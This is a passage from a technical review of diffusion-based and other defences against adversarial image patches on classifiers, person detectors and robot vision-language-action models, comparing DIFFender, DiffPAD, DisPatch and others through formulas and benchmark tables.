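The edge loss is used because infrared images lack texture, so outlines carry most of the information. An edge detector marks the edge pixels in the clean and repaired images, and the Dice loss, 1 − 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), measures the mismatch between the two sets, A and B. If the clean image has 100 edge pixels, the repaired one has 80, and they share 60, the loss is 1 − 120/180, or about 0.33. A second term does the same for the non-edge pixels. The edge term has a weight of 0.7 and the non-edge term 0.3, because edges cover few pixels and would otherwise have little effect on the total.

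Wei and colleagues tested both parts on YOLOv3. The table shows the percentage of pedestrians missed under two attacks. Adversarial Infrared Patches (AIP) optimises the shape and position of the insulating pieces, and Unified Adversarial Patch (UAP) uses special coatings that work on visible-light and infrared cameras at once.

| Version of DIFFender | No attack | AIP | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light version | 42.2 | 47.7 | 24.2 |
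| New losses, no infrared token | 22.7 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| Infrared token, no new losses | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Both | 7.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 |

Each part roughly halves the damage to clean images, and together they reduce it to 7.0%. The token helps more in repainting than in localization. Without an attack, the detector missed 14.8% of pedestrians when Wei and colleagues used the token only for repainting, and 19.5% when they used it only for localization. They think the token stops the generator from painting coloured, visible-light content into a heat image.

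The comparison with other defences covers two detectors, on 128 images of pedestrians that the undefended detector finds with high confidence.

| Detector and attack | No defence | JPEG compression | Total variation minimisation | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, no attack | 0.0 | 1.6 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| YOLOv3, AIP | 84.4 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 14.8 |
| YOLOv3, UAP | 89.1 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 10.2 |
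| Faster R-CNN, no attack | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, AIP | 86.7 | 85.9 | 47.7 | 17.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, UAP | 78.1 | 74.2 | 47.7 | 19.5 |

DIFFender cuts the number of people hidden by the UAP attack on YOLOv3 from 114 out of 128 to 13. The defence itself hides 9 when there is no attack, so the attack adds very little. These results show that ten infrared images and eight attacked ones are enough to adapt a visible-light purifier to infrared cameras. However, all the rival defences in the test are general image filters. Wei and colleagues included neither SAC nor Jedi, which might have found dark shapes on a warm body. They also describe no infrared attack optimised against the defence itself, so the results give little indication of how it would fare against an attacker who expected it.

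## Rebuilding without prompts: DiffPAD and later diffusion defences

DIFFender guides its diffusion model with text prompts and reaches its best accuracy only after those prompts have been tuned on attacked images. DiffPAD, which Fu and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2025, guides its diffusion model with a degraded copy of the attacked image instead of text. Fu and colleagues reason that the pixels outside the patch contain the content that decides the label, and that a moderately degraded copy keeps most of that content.

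### Finding the patch by shrinking the image

DiffPAD works on images of 256 × 256 pixels, in seven steps:

1. Shrink the attacked image to a quarter of its height and width, with each new pixel a weighted average of old ones.
2. Restore the full size with the diffusion model, in 20 runs of the network.
3. Subtract the restored image from the attacked one, pixel by pixel.
4. Compute a threshold τ from the mean error and count the pixels whose error exceeds it. The count is the estimated patch area.
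5. Slide a square window of that area over the error map and keep the position that covers the most pixels with an error above 9.
6. Mask the window.
7. Inpaint it with the same diffusion model, in another 20 runs.

Shrinking the image is meant to damage the patch. A patch covering 5% of the image has about 3,250 pixels (57 × 57), and only about 200 after shrinking. This removes its fine pattern, so in step 2 the diffusion model has to generate new detail. That detail resembles the photographs the model was trained on, so the restored area differs strongly from the patch. A stretch of sky has little detail to lose, so it comes back nearly unchanged. Fu and colleagues took the idea from the observation that image compression weakens patches.

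The diffusion model must also respect the small image while it restores the large one. At each denoising step DiffPAD takes the network's estimate x̂₀ of the clean image and replaces it with the image x̃₀ that minimises

‖shrink(x) − y‖² + η · ‖x − x̂₀‖²

where y is the small image and η sets how much weight the network's estimate gets. This problem has an exact solution that a computer can find quickly with Fourier transforms, so the restoration needs no training of its own. An older solution method, based on singular value decomposition, gave almost the same accuracy.

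The threshold in step 4 follows a straight line:

τ = 0.066 · MSE + 14.90

MSE is the mean squared difference between the attacked and the restored image, apparently on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. If the MSE is 300, the threshold is 34.7. If 3,136 pixels have an error above that, the window in step 5 measures 56 × 56. DiffPAD treats an image with an MSE below 62 as clean and does not change it. Some clean images exceed that limit, but DiffPAD draws only small windows on them, and in Fu and colleagues' examples the repainted areas look almost identical to the originals.

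Fu and colleagues present DiffPAD as needing less computation than DIFFender, with two rounds of image generation against at least four. The comparison is less favourable to DiffPAD when counted in network runs, because its search takes 20 runs while DIFFender's uses six one-step estimates.

### What Theorem 1 supports

The estimate of the patch area rests on the idea that a larger patch produces a proportionally larger restoration error. Fu and colleagues support it with a theorem, adapted from the bound that Nie and colleagues proved for DiffPure. Let xᶜ be the clean image, xᵃ the attacked one and x̂ᵃ the attacked image after diffusion. With probability at least 1 − ξ,

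‖x̂ᵃ − xᶜ‖ ≤ b · |A| + γ · C_s + √(e^γ − 1) · C_ξ

where |A| is the number of pixels in the patch, b is the most that the attacker changes any one of them, γ is the total amount of noise that the process adds, C_s bounds the network's output, and C_ξ depends on ξ and the size of the image. In words, the purified image is no further from the clean one than the sum of three things: the damage done by the patch, the network's own contribution, and the randomness of the noise.

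The proof follows the image to full noise and back. Without the network's contribution, the round trip would return xᵃ plus Gaussian noise with variance 2(e^γ − 1). The network adds a correction of size at most γ · C_s. The triangle inequality then lets Fu and colleagues add up the sizes of the parts, and a standard result on the length of Gaussian vectors supplies C_ξ. Since the attacked and clean images differ by at most b · |A|, a second use of the triangle inequality gives

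‖x̂ᵃ − xᵃ‖ ≤ 2b · |A| + γ · C_s + √(e^γ − 1) · C_ξ

This version is the useful one because a defender has both images on its left-hand side. The right-hand side grows linearly with the patch area.

But a growing upper bound doesn't show that the error grows, since an error of 50 for every patch, large or small, would also satisfy the inequality. The bound is also too loose to constrain anything. With the noise schedule from the DiffPure calculation, γ is about 10 and the last term alone exceeds 95,000. Two images of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, with values from −1 to 1, can never be more than 887 apart, so the inequality would hold for any pair of such images.

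The linear shape is partly a choice. If each patch pixel changes by at most b, the distance between the attacked and clean images is at most b · √|A|, because Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Quadrupling the patch area therefore doubles the bound. Fu and colleagues' term b · |A| is correct but looser. Squaring the tighter bound gives a limit on the squared distance that grows linearly with patch area, which may be why a line through the mean squared error works in practice.

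The theorem differs from the method in two further ways. The proof covers a process that adds noise to the attacked image and then removes it, whereas DiffPAD restores a shrunken copy under constraints. The theorem also relates the error to the patch area, while the formula for τ relates the error to a threshold. Fu and colleagues assume the relation to the threshold without deriving it.

The case for the formula is therefore empirical. Fu and colleagues used the AdvP and LaVAN attacks to make patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image, at random positions, against two recent classifiers, ConvNeXt and the transformer Swin-V2. For each example they searched for the threshold that gave the best estimate of the patch's true area, then plotted that threshold against the error. The points lie close to a line, but there are only 25 examples per attack. The fit does not show whether the formula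 holds for patches of 1% or 15%, or for real stickers.

Fu and colleagues measured localization on the same three patch sizes, two attacks and two classifiers that they used for the fit, and mean intersection over union ranged from 80.4% to 86.7%. That is good for a method with no trained patch detector, but it leaves room for error at the edges. A 57 × 57 window that sits three pixels too far right and three too low scores 81% but exposes a tenth of the patch. The window is always a single square, so the method assumes one compact patch.

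### Filling the hole

For the inpainting, DiffPAD keeps the same diffusion model and changes only the formula that corrects the network's estimate:

x̃₀ = (M ⊙ y + η · x̂₀) / (M + η)

Here M is 1 on the pixels DiffPAD keeps and 0 in the hole, the reverse of the mask in the general purifier formula. y is the attacked image with the hole cut out, and the weight is η = ᾱ_t · σ² / (1 − ᾱ_t), with σ = 0.001.

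Suppose a known pixel has brightness 0.80 and the network's estimate for it is 0.30. Halfway through the process, at ᾱ_t = 0.25, η is about 0.0000003, and the formula gives (0.80 + 0.0000003 × 0.30) / 1.0000003, which is 0.80 to six decimal places. Near the last step, at ᾱ_t = 0.9999, η is about 0.01 and the result is 0.803 / 1.01 = 0.795. Both results are close to the pixel's real brightness. For a masked pixel with the same estimate, M and M ⊙ y are both 0, so the formula reduces to η × 0.30 / η = 0.30, which is the network's estimate, whatever η is.

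The filled region still matches its surroundings because DiffPAD adds the next, smaller amount of noise to x̃₀ and passes the whole image, including the true pixels, back to the network.

### How well DiffPAD restores accuracy

Fu and colleagues ran the main test on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They optimised the AdvP and LaVAN patches for 500 steps against the undefended classifier, so the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The table shows accuracy in percent.

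| Defence | ConvNeXt, no attack | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, no attack | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.3 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| DiffPure | 76.4 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 75.3 |
| SAC | 80.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| Jedi | 82.2 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
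| DiffPAD | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 81.4 |

With DiffPAD, ConvNeXt scores 82.3% whether or not it is attacked, 1.6 points below its undefended clean accuracy. DiffPAD's lead over the next-best defence is small, at 2.0 points against AdvP on ConvNeXt and 0.6 against LaVAN on Swin-V2. An accuracy near 82% on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.2 points. Fu and colleagues averaged over three runs, which reduces the variation from the diffusion model's randomness but not from the choice of images.

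JPEG compression does not try to find the patch, yet it raises ConvNeXt's accuracy from 4.7% to 74.9%. DiffPure does about as well, although it failed in Wei and colleagues' test, where the attacker knew about the defence. Almost any disturbance evidently breaks these patches, so the test can only rank defences within the last eight points or so. DiffPAD also did best in the adaptive test, which is harder. GDPA lowered ConvNeXt only to 77.1%, and DiffPAD raised that to 80.4%, against 80.1% for Jedi.

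DiffPAD's accuracy depends mostly on locating the patch. When Fu and colleagues left out patch detection and passed the restored image to the classifier, ConvNeXt reached 70.7% accuracy against AdvP, less than with JPEG compression. Shrinking and restoring the whole image breaks up the patch but also blurs everything else. When they kept detection and skipped the inpainting, accuracy changed by about two points at most.

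There is less evidence on faces. Fu and colleagues switched to diffusion weights trained on portraits, kept all other settings, and used GDPA to attack an older face classifier, VGG16. They show restored faces from two separate runs. The fills differed, but the classifier identified the faces correctly with high confidence in both runs. They do not report a success rate.

The shrink-and-restore step also helps somewhat against faint perturbations. On Inception-v3, without the patch detection, it kept 50% to 53% accuracy under three standard attacks, while DiffPure kept 64% to 66%. SAC kept 3% to 20%, because it relies on detecting a patch and these attacks don't use one.

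### Diffbias: reading the patch off the denoising process

*Diffbias* (2026, *Neurocomputing*), a defence for object detectors, also uses a single diffusion model to find and fill the patch. DIFFender looks for disagreement between estimates made at one noise level, and DiffPAD compares the finished restoration with the input, whereas Diffbias tracks the model's predictions during denoising. The model was trained to denoise natural images, and its prediction error, the "prediction bias" of the name, is markedly different on a patch than on clean content.

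The search has three parts:

- An adaptive sampling strategy concentrates on the denoising steps that matter most. This makes sense, because at the start the picture is almost pure noise, and by the end there is little left to predict.
- An energy score measures how abnormal the path of the estimates is. It combines a "kinetic" and a "potential" term. By analogy with a moving particle, these presumably capture how fast an estimate changes between steps and how far it lies from where it should be.
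- A weighting by similarity and a check for consistency along the path, taken in strides, suppress false signals from the background.

The diffusion model then repaints the region. *Diffbias* claims state-of-the-art detection under digital and physical attacks on the INRIA, COCO and APRICOT image sets, without loss on clean images. If these results hold up, they would answer one objection to DiffPAD, that its threshold depends on constants fitted to a narrow range of patches.

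### DisPatch: regenerate everything, then keep most of the original

*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order by regenerating the whole image before looking for a patch. Ma and colleagues call it the first diffusion-based defence for object detection, although the infrared version of DIFFender also protects pedestrian detectors.

An inpainting model needs the surrounding image to fill a hole, so it can't redraw a whole picture at once. Ma and colleagues get round this by dividing each 512 × 512 image into a 32 × 32 checkerboard of squares, each 16 × 16 pixels. In one pass the model repaints the white squares using the black ones as context, and in a parallel pass it does the reverse. Joining the repainted squares gives a complete new image.

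The defence then computes the colour distance between the original and regenerated images at every pixel and smooths the result. K-means clustering splits the pixels into two groups by placing two centres and assigning each distance to the nearer one. If the distances cluster around 0.05 for the scene and 0.55 for the patch, the dividing line falls at 0.30. Pixels in the high group take their regenerated values, and the rest keep their original ones.

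Clustering removes the need to choose a threshold, but it always produces two groups. On a clean image with distances between 0.01 and 0.20, the larger ones still go into the suspect group and those pixels are repainted. Ma and colleagues accept this because a repainted area of lawn still looks like lawn, and the results support them. Across three detectors, YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and the transformer DETR, AP@0.5 for people on clean images rose slightly, from 0.939 to 0.951. Recall, averaged over a range of overlap thresholds, fell from 0.718 to 0.705.

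The table compares the defences on two kinds of attack. The hiding attacks conceal people in 288 photographs from the INRIA collection, with a patch on every person. The phantom attacks use the 873 APRICOT test photographs of printed patches, and for these the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. PAD is a defence unrelated to DiffPAD. It finds patches using image statistics and a general segmentation model, then blacks them out.

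| Defence | Hiding: AP@0.5 | Hiding: average recall | Phantom, chosen class: success | Phantom, any class: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.627 | 0.082 | 0.424 |
| SAC | 0.701 | 0.610 | 0.030 | 0.411 |
| Jedi | 0.834 | 0.637 | 0.033 | 0.337 |
| NutNet | 0.812 | 0.658 | 0.033 | 0.250 |
| PAD | 0.872 | 0.681 | 0.017 | 0.338 |
| DisPatch | 0.893 | 0.667 | 0.013 | 0.248 |

DisPatch is the only method near the top in every column, but its leads are narrow and a quarter of the untargeted phantom attacks still work against it. PAD does well against hiding attacks but worse against phantoms, partly because some detectors report its black areas as objects. NutNet does well against phantoms but worse against hiding attacks. On Faster R-CNN, DisPatch clearly lost to PAD against an adversarial texture that simulates clothing, scoring 0.818 to PAD's 0.888.

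Ma and colleagues printed one hiding patch at 12 × 12 inches and filmed a person wearing it. The patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 99% of indoor frames without a defence and in 20% with DisPatch. Outdoors, DisPatch reduced this rate from 80% to 17% in bright light and from 100% to 26% in shadow. The test was strict on the defence, because a person detected with less than 90% confidence counted as hidden.

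The images that DisPatch returns often still show patch-like patterns, as one would expect from the checkerboard. Inside a patch, each square that the model repaints has patch squares on all four sides, so the model partly continues the pattern. The defence seems to work more by breaking up the pattern than by restoring what lay underneath. This fits the experiment in which Lin and colleagues recovered most of the lost detection by covering a random half of a hiding patch's pixels.

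Two of Ma and colleagues' experiments support this reading. Raising the number of denoising steps from 5 to 50 made the pictures more detailed but barely changed AP@0.5 under attack, which went from 0.903 to 0.901. Replacing the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, a simpler network that learns to fill in missing blocks, lowered AP@0.5 by about 1% in a small test. High-quality generation seems to matter little here, while the size of the squares matters more. With a 64 × 64 checkerboard the model had too little context, and AP@0.5 for YOLOv3 under the standard hiding attack dropped to 0.747.

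### Models that read and models that act

Few diffusion defences have been applied to models that combine images with language. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes DiffCAP, a purifier that looks for the smallest amount of noise each image needs and then denoises the image. It targets adversarial perturbations and, like DiffPure, treats the whole image, so its better choice of noise level would probably not help much against patches.

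Classical image repair gives a rough baseline for diffusion methods. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a patch fooled infrared vision-language models in 94.33% of attempts. Blind image repair cut that to 45.33%, and the same kind of repair cut it to 24.67% when given the patch's location. About 21 percentage points of the blind defence's failures thus come from not knowing where the patch is, a problem that DiffPAD and Diffbias address directly.

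Robots pose a different difficulty because a wrong movement changes what the camera sees next. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects one such model, OpenVLA, without a generative model. It chooses from nine simple image edits, including grey fill, blurring and Telea's inpainting. The defence uses OpenVLA's attention to find suspicious regions, discounting the places where the robot's arm is known to be. It then tries the edits and keeps one that draws attention away from the region and makes the model more certain of its next movement. The table shows the share of simulated tasks completed under an attack that pushes the robot's movements as far off as possible.

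| Defence | Tasks completed, % |
|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 68.75 |
| None | 0.00 |
| RECLAIM, grey fill only | 37.50 |
| PAD | 40.83 |
| RECLAIM, Telea inpainting only | 47.92 |
| RECLAIM, all edits | 52.92 |

Inpainting did ten points better than grey fill, but the grey version also used a different rule for keeping an edit over time, so the fill may not explain the whole gap. On the two task groups where Zhu and colleagues ran APEX, which fills patches with a learned inpainting network, it completed 47.5% of tasks, while RECLAIM with Telea's formula alone completed 59.2%. The two defences also locate patches differently. Zhu and colleagues ran no diffusion defence, and they object that DIFFender would need both diffusion runs and prompt tuning.

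Other defences for robots leave the image as it is. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a defence that compares where the model appears to locate the robot with the position given by the robot's joint sensors. If the two disagree, the defence blocks the suspect image regions inside the model's attention layers.

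Removing a patch may not help a robot if the patch has already disturbed its movements. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) let a patch disturb a robot model in simulation, removed it completely, and let the same model continue. When they removed the patch as soon as it began to affect the robot's movements, 77.9% of the long tasks could still succeed. After two seconds, 36.2% could, compared with 95.7% after an equally long exposure to a random patch of the same size. Random movement errors as large as those the attack had caused left 89.9% of tasks recoverable, so the optimised patch had led the robot into states that were unusually hard to recover from.

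## Which patches defeat the repair?

Most of the results so far come from the teams that built the defences, and each team chose its own patches, models and patch sizes. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. They made 94 patches and pasted each into 1,000 photographs, for a dataset of 94,000 images.

### An independent benchmark

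Zheng and colleagues optimised each patch against a detector, with full access to its weights. For hiding attacks, they put the patch on every labelled person in the image. The score is AP@0.5 for the person class, so a high number means the detector still finds people. Nine of the defences are empirical, meaning they have no proof of robustness, and the table covers seven of them. PAD and NutNet appeared in earlier comparisons. NAPGuard is a trained patch detector designed for naturalistic patches. The lowest score is for the worst combination of attack and detector.

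| Defence | No attack | Attacked, mean | Attacked, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

DIFFender has the lowest mean of all nine. The undefended figure of 30.74 is hard to reconcile with the paper's separate results for five attacks, which average about 52 without a defence. That figure may reflect only the strongest attacks, in which case the gains over it are smaller than they look, but the order of the defences stays the same.

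Results were similar for appearing attacks. Zheng and colleagues made one such patch for YOLOv2 and pasted it into scenes without people. PAD and NutNet cut the AP of the phantom people to zero on all six detectors tested. DIFFender cut it from 35.43 to 6.72 on YOLOv2 but raised it from 2.99 to 12.58 on SSD. SAC, which generates no content, also raised it on SSD, so invented content probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

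### Why DIFFender ranks so low here

Kang and colleagues ranked DIFFender ahead of SAC, Jedi and LGS, but all three ranked ahead of DIFFender in the benchmark. Several differences between the tests could have caused the reversal.

The most obvious difference is the task. Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender on classification and face recognition in visible light, but their detector tests all used infrared images. In classification, a few wrongly repainted areas in the background often do no harm, but a detector has to find every person in the scene, and a stray mask may damage the image of any of them. The patches can also be much smaller in detection. A patch on a distant pedestrian might be 20 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image. When the image is enlarged to 512 pixels, the usual input size for Stable Diffusion, the patch is about as wide as three of the latent cells in which DIFFender draws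 its mask.

DIFFender's masks were indeed poor. Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap between estimated and true masks in two ways. One averages the overlap image by image. The other pools the pixels of all images first:

pooled overlap = Σ TP / Σ (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts patch pixels inside the mask, FP clean pixels inside it and FN patch pixels outside it. Suppose a defence finds 900 of 1,000 patch pixels in each of two images, but in the second it also marks 20,000 pixels of background. The image-by-image average is 0.47, and the pooled score is 1,800 / 22,000, or 0.08.

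DIFFender's pooled score was between 7.7% and 13.8% against five kinds of patch. Its score of 8.4% against one of them could mean that the mask covers the whole patch but is 12 times too large, or equally that it is the right size but covers only 15% of the patch. The pooled score was lower than the image-by-image average, which Zheng and colleagues read as a sign that a defence marks large areas of background. DIFFender's loss of six points on clean images fits that reading.

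Poor overlap doesn't always mean a weak defence, though. NutNet's pooled score against the same patch was only 18%, yet NutNet gained 31 points of AP, while DIFFender gained 11. NAPGuard had by far the most accurate masks but did slightly worse overall than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare defences by the AP of the attacked object rather than by how well they find patches.

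Two choices in the set-up also affect the order. Kang and colleagues had not published all of DIFFender's code, so Zheng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts from the paper, and errors in the reconstruction could explain some of the gap. They also replaced LGS's smoothing step with the constant fill used for the other defences. Attackers now usually optimise patches to be smooth, and Zheng and colleagues think smoothing no longer removes them. The 71.58 is therefore the score for LGS's search method with constant fill, and the original LGS would probably do worse.

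The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. On Inception-v3, DIFFender led LGS by 33 and 21 points in the two tests where the attacker optimised against the defence, but by only 8 and 4 points in the other two. The benchmark's main comparison uses attackers who ignore the defence, which removes most of DIFFender's advantage.

On YOLOv7, DIFFender lowered AP under attack from 65.14 with no defence to 56.53. YOLOv7 resisted the patches better than any other detector in the benchmark, so a defence had less accuracy to recover. DIFFender also lowered AP on clean images from 95.58 to 84.26, so the side effects of the repair evidently outweighed its benefit. NutNet lowered AP under attack too, but only to 63.66.

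A second independent comparison ranks the defences differently again. In the tests by Ma and colleagues on photographs of people, Jedi scored slightly higher than NutNet on AP@0.5, whereas Zheng and colleagues found NutNet 18 points ahead. SAC was barely better than no defence. PAD was near the top in both studies. Before using a published ranking to choose among the others, an operator needs to check that the patches and detectors tested resemble their own.

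### Patch size

When Zheng and colleagues varied the size of the patch, the defences located larger patches more accurately but protected the detector less well. A larger patch gives the search more pixels, and slight errors at its edges matter less. But it also hides more of the person, and removing it doesn't restore what it hid. When Lin and colleagues covered parts of people with harmless grey squares, the largest square cut YOLOv2's AP@0.5 from 0.847 to 0.334.

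The same two effects may explain why DIFFender's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly as the patch grew from 0.5% to 5% of the image and fell steeply beyond that. The rise is small enough to be chance, but SAC followed the same pattern. Against the smallest patches, Jedi did slightly worse than no defence.

The image content hidden by large patches probably explains only part of DIFFender's fall. Hayes's classical inpainting, given the exact position of the patch, still restored 88.0% of images when the patch covered 10% of the image. DIFFender managed 70.5% at that size. Its generator is far better, but it had to estimate the mask, and its prompts were tuned on smaller patches. The classifiers and attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better mask would recover some of what DIFFender loses on large patches.

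### Several patches

Zheng and colleagues also ran the defences against one, two and three patches made with T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors. The table gives AP@0.5 for people. The paper gives no three-patch result for ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors.

| Defence | YOLOv3: 1 | 2 | 3 | Faster R-CNN: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 36.5 |
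| SAC | 61.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 61.4 |
| Jedi | 68.4 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| DIFFender | 69.4 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2 | 68.9 | – | 71.5 | 71.0 | – |
| LGS | 78.4 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |

Most defences lost three to seven points when patches were added, about as much as the undefended detectors did. ObjectSeeker lost half a point or less when a second patch was added. Of the defences with results for three patches, DIFFender lost the least, 1.4 points on YOLOv3 and 2.6 on Faster R-CNN. It makes its mask by applying a threshold to each cell, without assuming how many patches there are. SAC also remained effective, although by its formula the completion step returns nothing when the segmenter finds two separate squares of equal size. The segmenter's own mask seems to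 have been enough.

The decline was much steeper in Sharma and colleagues' classification test, where four patches cut Image Resurfacing's accuracy to 22.8%. In a detection test the patches presumably sit on different people, so only one patch hides part of each person, whereas in a classification test they all hide parts of the same scene.

ObjectSeeker depends on an assumption about the number of patches, and Ma and colleagues tested it on photographs that mostly showed several patched people. It lowered AP@0.5 from 0.704 to 0.497, averaged over Faster R-CNN and DETR. Against one attack on Faster R-CNN, the score was 0.510 without ObjectSeeker and 0.184 with it. Zheng and colleagues also report that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

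Fu and colleagues designed DiffPAD for a single patch and tested it only that way. Its behaviour with a second one follows from the steps of the method. DiffPAD counts every pixel with a large restoration error, wherever it lies, and draws one square window with that area. Take two patches of 50 × 50 pixels, and suppose the count is exact:

1. The count is 5,000 pixels, so the window measures about 71 × 71.
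2. The window moves to the position with the most flagged pixels. If the patches are more than about 20 pixels apart, it can hold only one of them.
3. DiffPAD repaints that patch and about 2,500 clean pixels around it.
4. The second patch reaches the classifier untouched.

If the remaining patch is as strong as those in Fu and colleagues' tests, which left ConvNeXt at 4.7% accuracy, the repair achieves almost nothing. Running DiffPAD again on its output might remove the second patch, since the count would then be about right, but each extra round would need another 40 runs of the diffusion network.

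### Shape

The single square window is also a problem for even one patch if it isn't square. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPAD assumes the patch is square, or at least that a square can enclose it, and give adversarial eyeglasses as an exception. The limit seems stricter than that, because the window has the same area as the patch and so can't fully enclose any other shape.

| Shape of the patch | Share of the patch left exposed by the best window |
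|---|---|
| Square | 0% |
| Circle | 9% |
| Rectangle, 2 : 1 | 29% |
| Rectangle, 4 : 1 | 50% |

For the 2 : 1 rectangle, with sides 2a and a, the window has sides of √2 · a ≈ 1.41a, so it covers the full height but only 71% of the length. These figures assume a perfect count and a patch aligned with the image. Overestimating the area would increase coverage, and tilting the patch would usually reduce it. Coverage would be lowest for a pair of glasses, which is mostly thin strips around empty space.

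Defences that mark pixels or cells individually have no such problem in principle. Zheng and colleagues tried patches of five shapes, with these AP@0.5 scores after the defence:

| Defence | Square | Rectangle | Circle | Dog | Cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 48.89 | 4.17 | 40.42 | 52.36 | 54.20 |
| DIFFender | 57.35 | 27.40 | 62.74 | 67.28 | 61.02 |
| Jedi | 62.98 | 35.24 | 69.24 | 67.24 | 64.37 |
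| LGS | 67.30 | 30.56 | 56.27 | 71.56 | 65.69 |
| NAPGuard | 78.54 | 52.21 | 75.49 | 74.09 | 77.36 |
| PAD | 79.85 | 59.04 | 78.58 | 84.19 | 85.28 |
| NutNet | 81.94 | 64.14 | 83.12 | 82.83 | 83.42 |

DIFFender, PAD and NutNet did about as well on circular, dog-shaped and cartoon-shaped patches as on square ones, or better. Zheng and colleagues report that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes because it draws rectangular boxes, but the drop is at most 4.5 points.

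The columns aren't strictly comparable, because each shape comes from a different attack and the paper gives no undefended scores for them. The low scores in the rectangle column probably come more from the attack, AdvCloak, than from the patch shape. AdvCloak warps the patch during optimisation to imitate creases in cloth, and SAC hardly recognised the warped patch.

### Patches that look like pictures

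Two of the benchmark's attacks use naturalistic patches. GNAP searches the output of a GAN for a picture of a dog that hides people from the detector, and DM-NAP searches the output of Stable Diffusion for a Pomeranian that does the same. The table compares them with T-SEA and with AdvPatch, a well-known hiding attack on person detectors. T-SEA and AdvPatch both start from noise or plain pixel values and produce abstract patterns.

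| Attack | No defence | SAC | DIFFender | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 47.58 | 79.21 | 68.03 | 73.55 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 52.37 | 51.59 | 74.36 | 72.32 | 68.36 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 73.47 | 67.51 | 81.26 | 80.50 | 83.15 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 71.42 | 72.08 | 74.01 | 81.32 | 84.59 |

SAC had no effect on either dog patch. DIFFender lowered AP under GNAP from 73.48 to 67.51 and barely changed it under DM-NAP. The drop of about six points under GNAP is almost the same as DIFFender's average loss on clean images. DIFFender therefore seems to have done little against the patch itself, even though its masks overlapped GNAP patches slightly better than any other patches.

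These patches are hard to remove but weak. Without a defence, the detectors still reached an AP above 70 against them, about twice their AP against T-SEA. An attacker facing SAC or DIFFender would still hide more people with an abstract pattern. A dog picture does draw less attention from people, and it keeps its small effect when a defence is added.

Ma and colleagues tested the same GAN-based attack on three detectors, and the results agree closely. SAC again had no effect, and PAD again gained about 10 points. DisPatch did best, raising the average AP@0.5 from 0.766 to 0.890. It repaints alternate squares of the image, which would disrupt a patch that looks like a dog as much as an abstract one. DIFFender relies on the diffusion model having difficulty restoring the patch, and Stable Diffusion has no obvious difficulty with dogs. DM-NAP even generates its patches with the same family of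 models that DIFFender uses.

#### Frequency or distribution

Researchers had usually assumed that naturalistic patches are harder to defend against because they vary about as much as their surroundings, while abstract patches stand out because they contain a lot of high-frequency content, meaning rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds and found little difference in high-frequency content. They propose that the difficulty comes from the data distribution, because a trained defence has learned what one family of patches looks like and the dog patches don't belong to it.

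Their evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are by comparing the mean and covariance of their Inception network features. Among patches made for Faster R-CNN, the three abstract attacks had FIDs of 57 to 75 from one another, while the dog patches had FIDs of 149 to 173 from the abstract attacks.

Abstract patches can also escape a trained detector if they are unfamiliar enough. TC-EGA is an abstract attack that generates repeating textures, and its patches for YOLOv2 lay unusually far from the other abstract ones, at distances of 142 to 163. NAPGuard did badly on these patches, with an AP of 47.48 on YOLOv2 compared with 72.87 against T-SEA.

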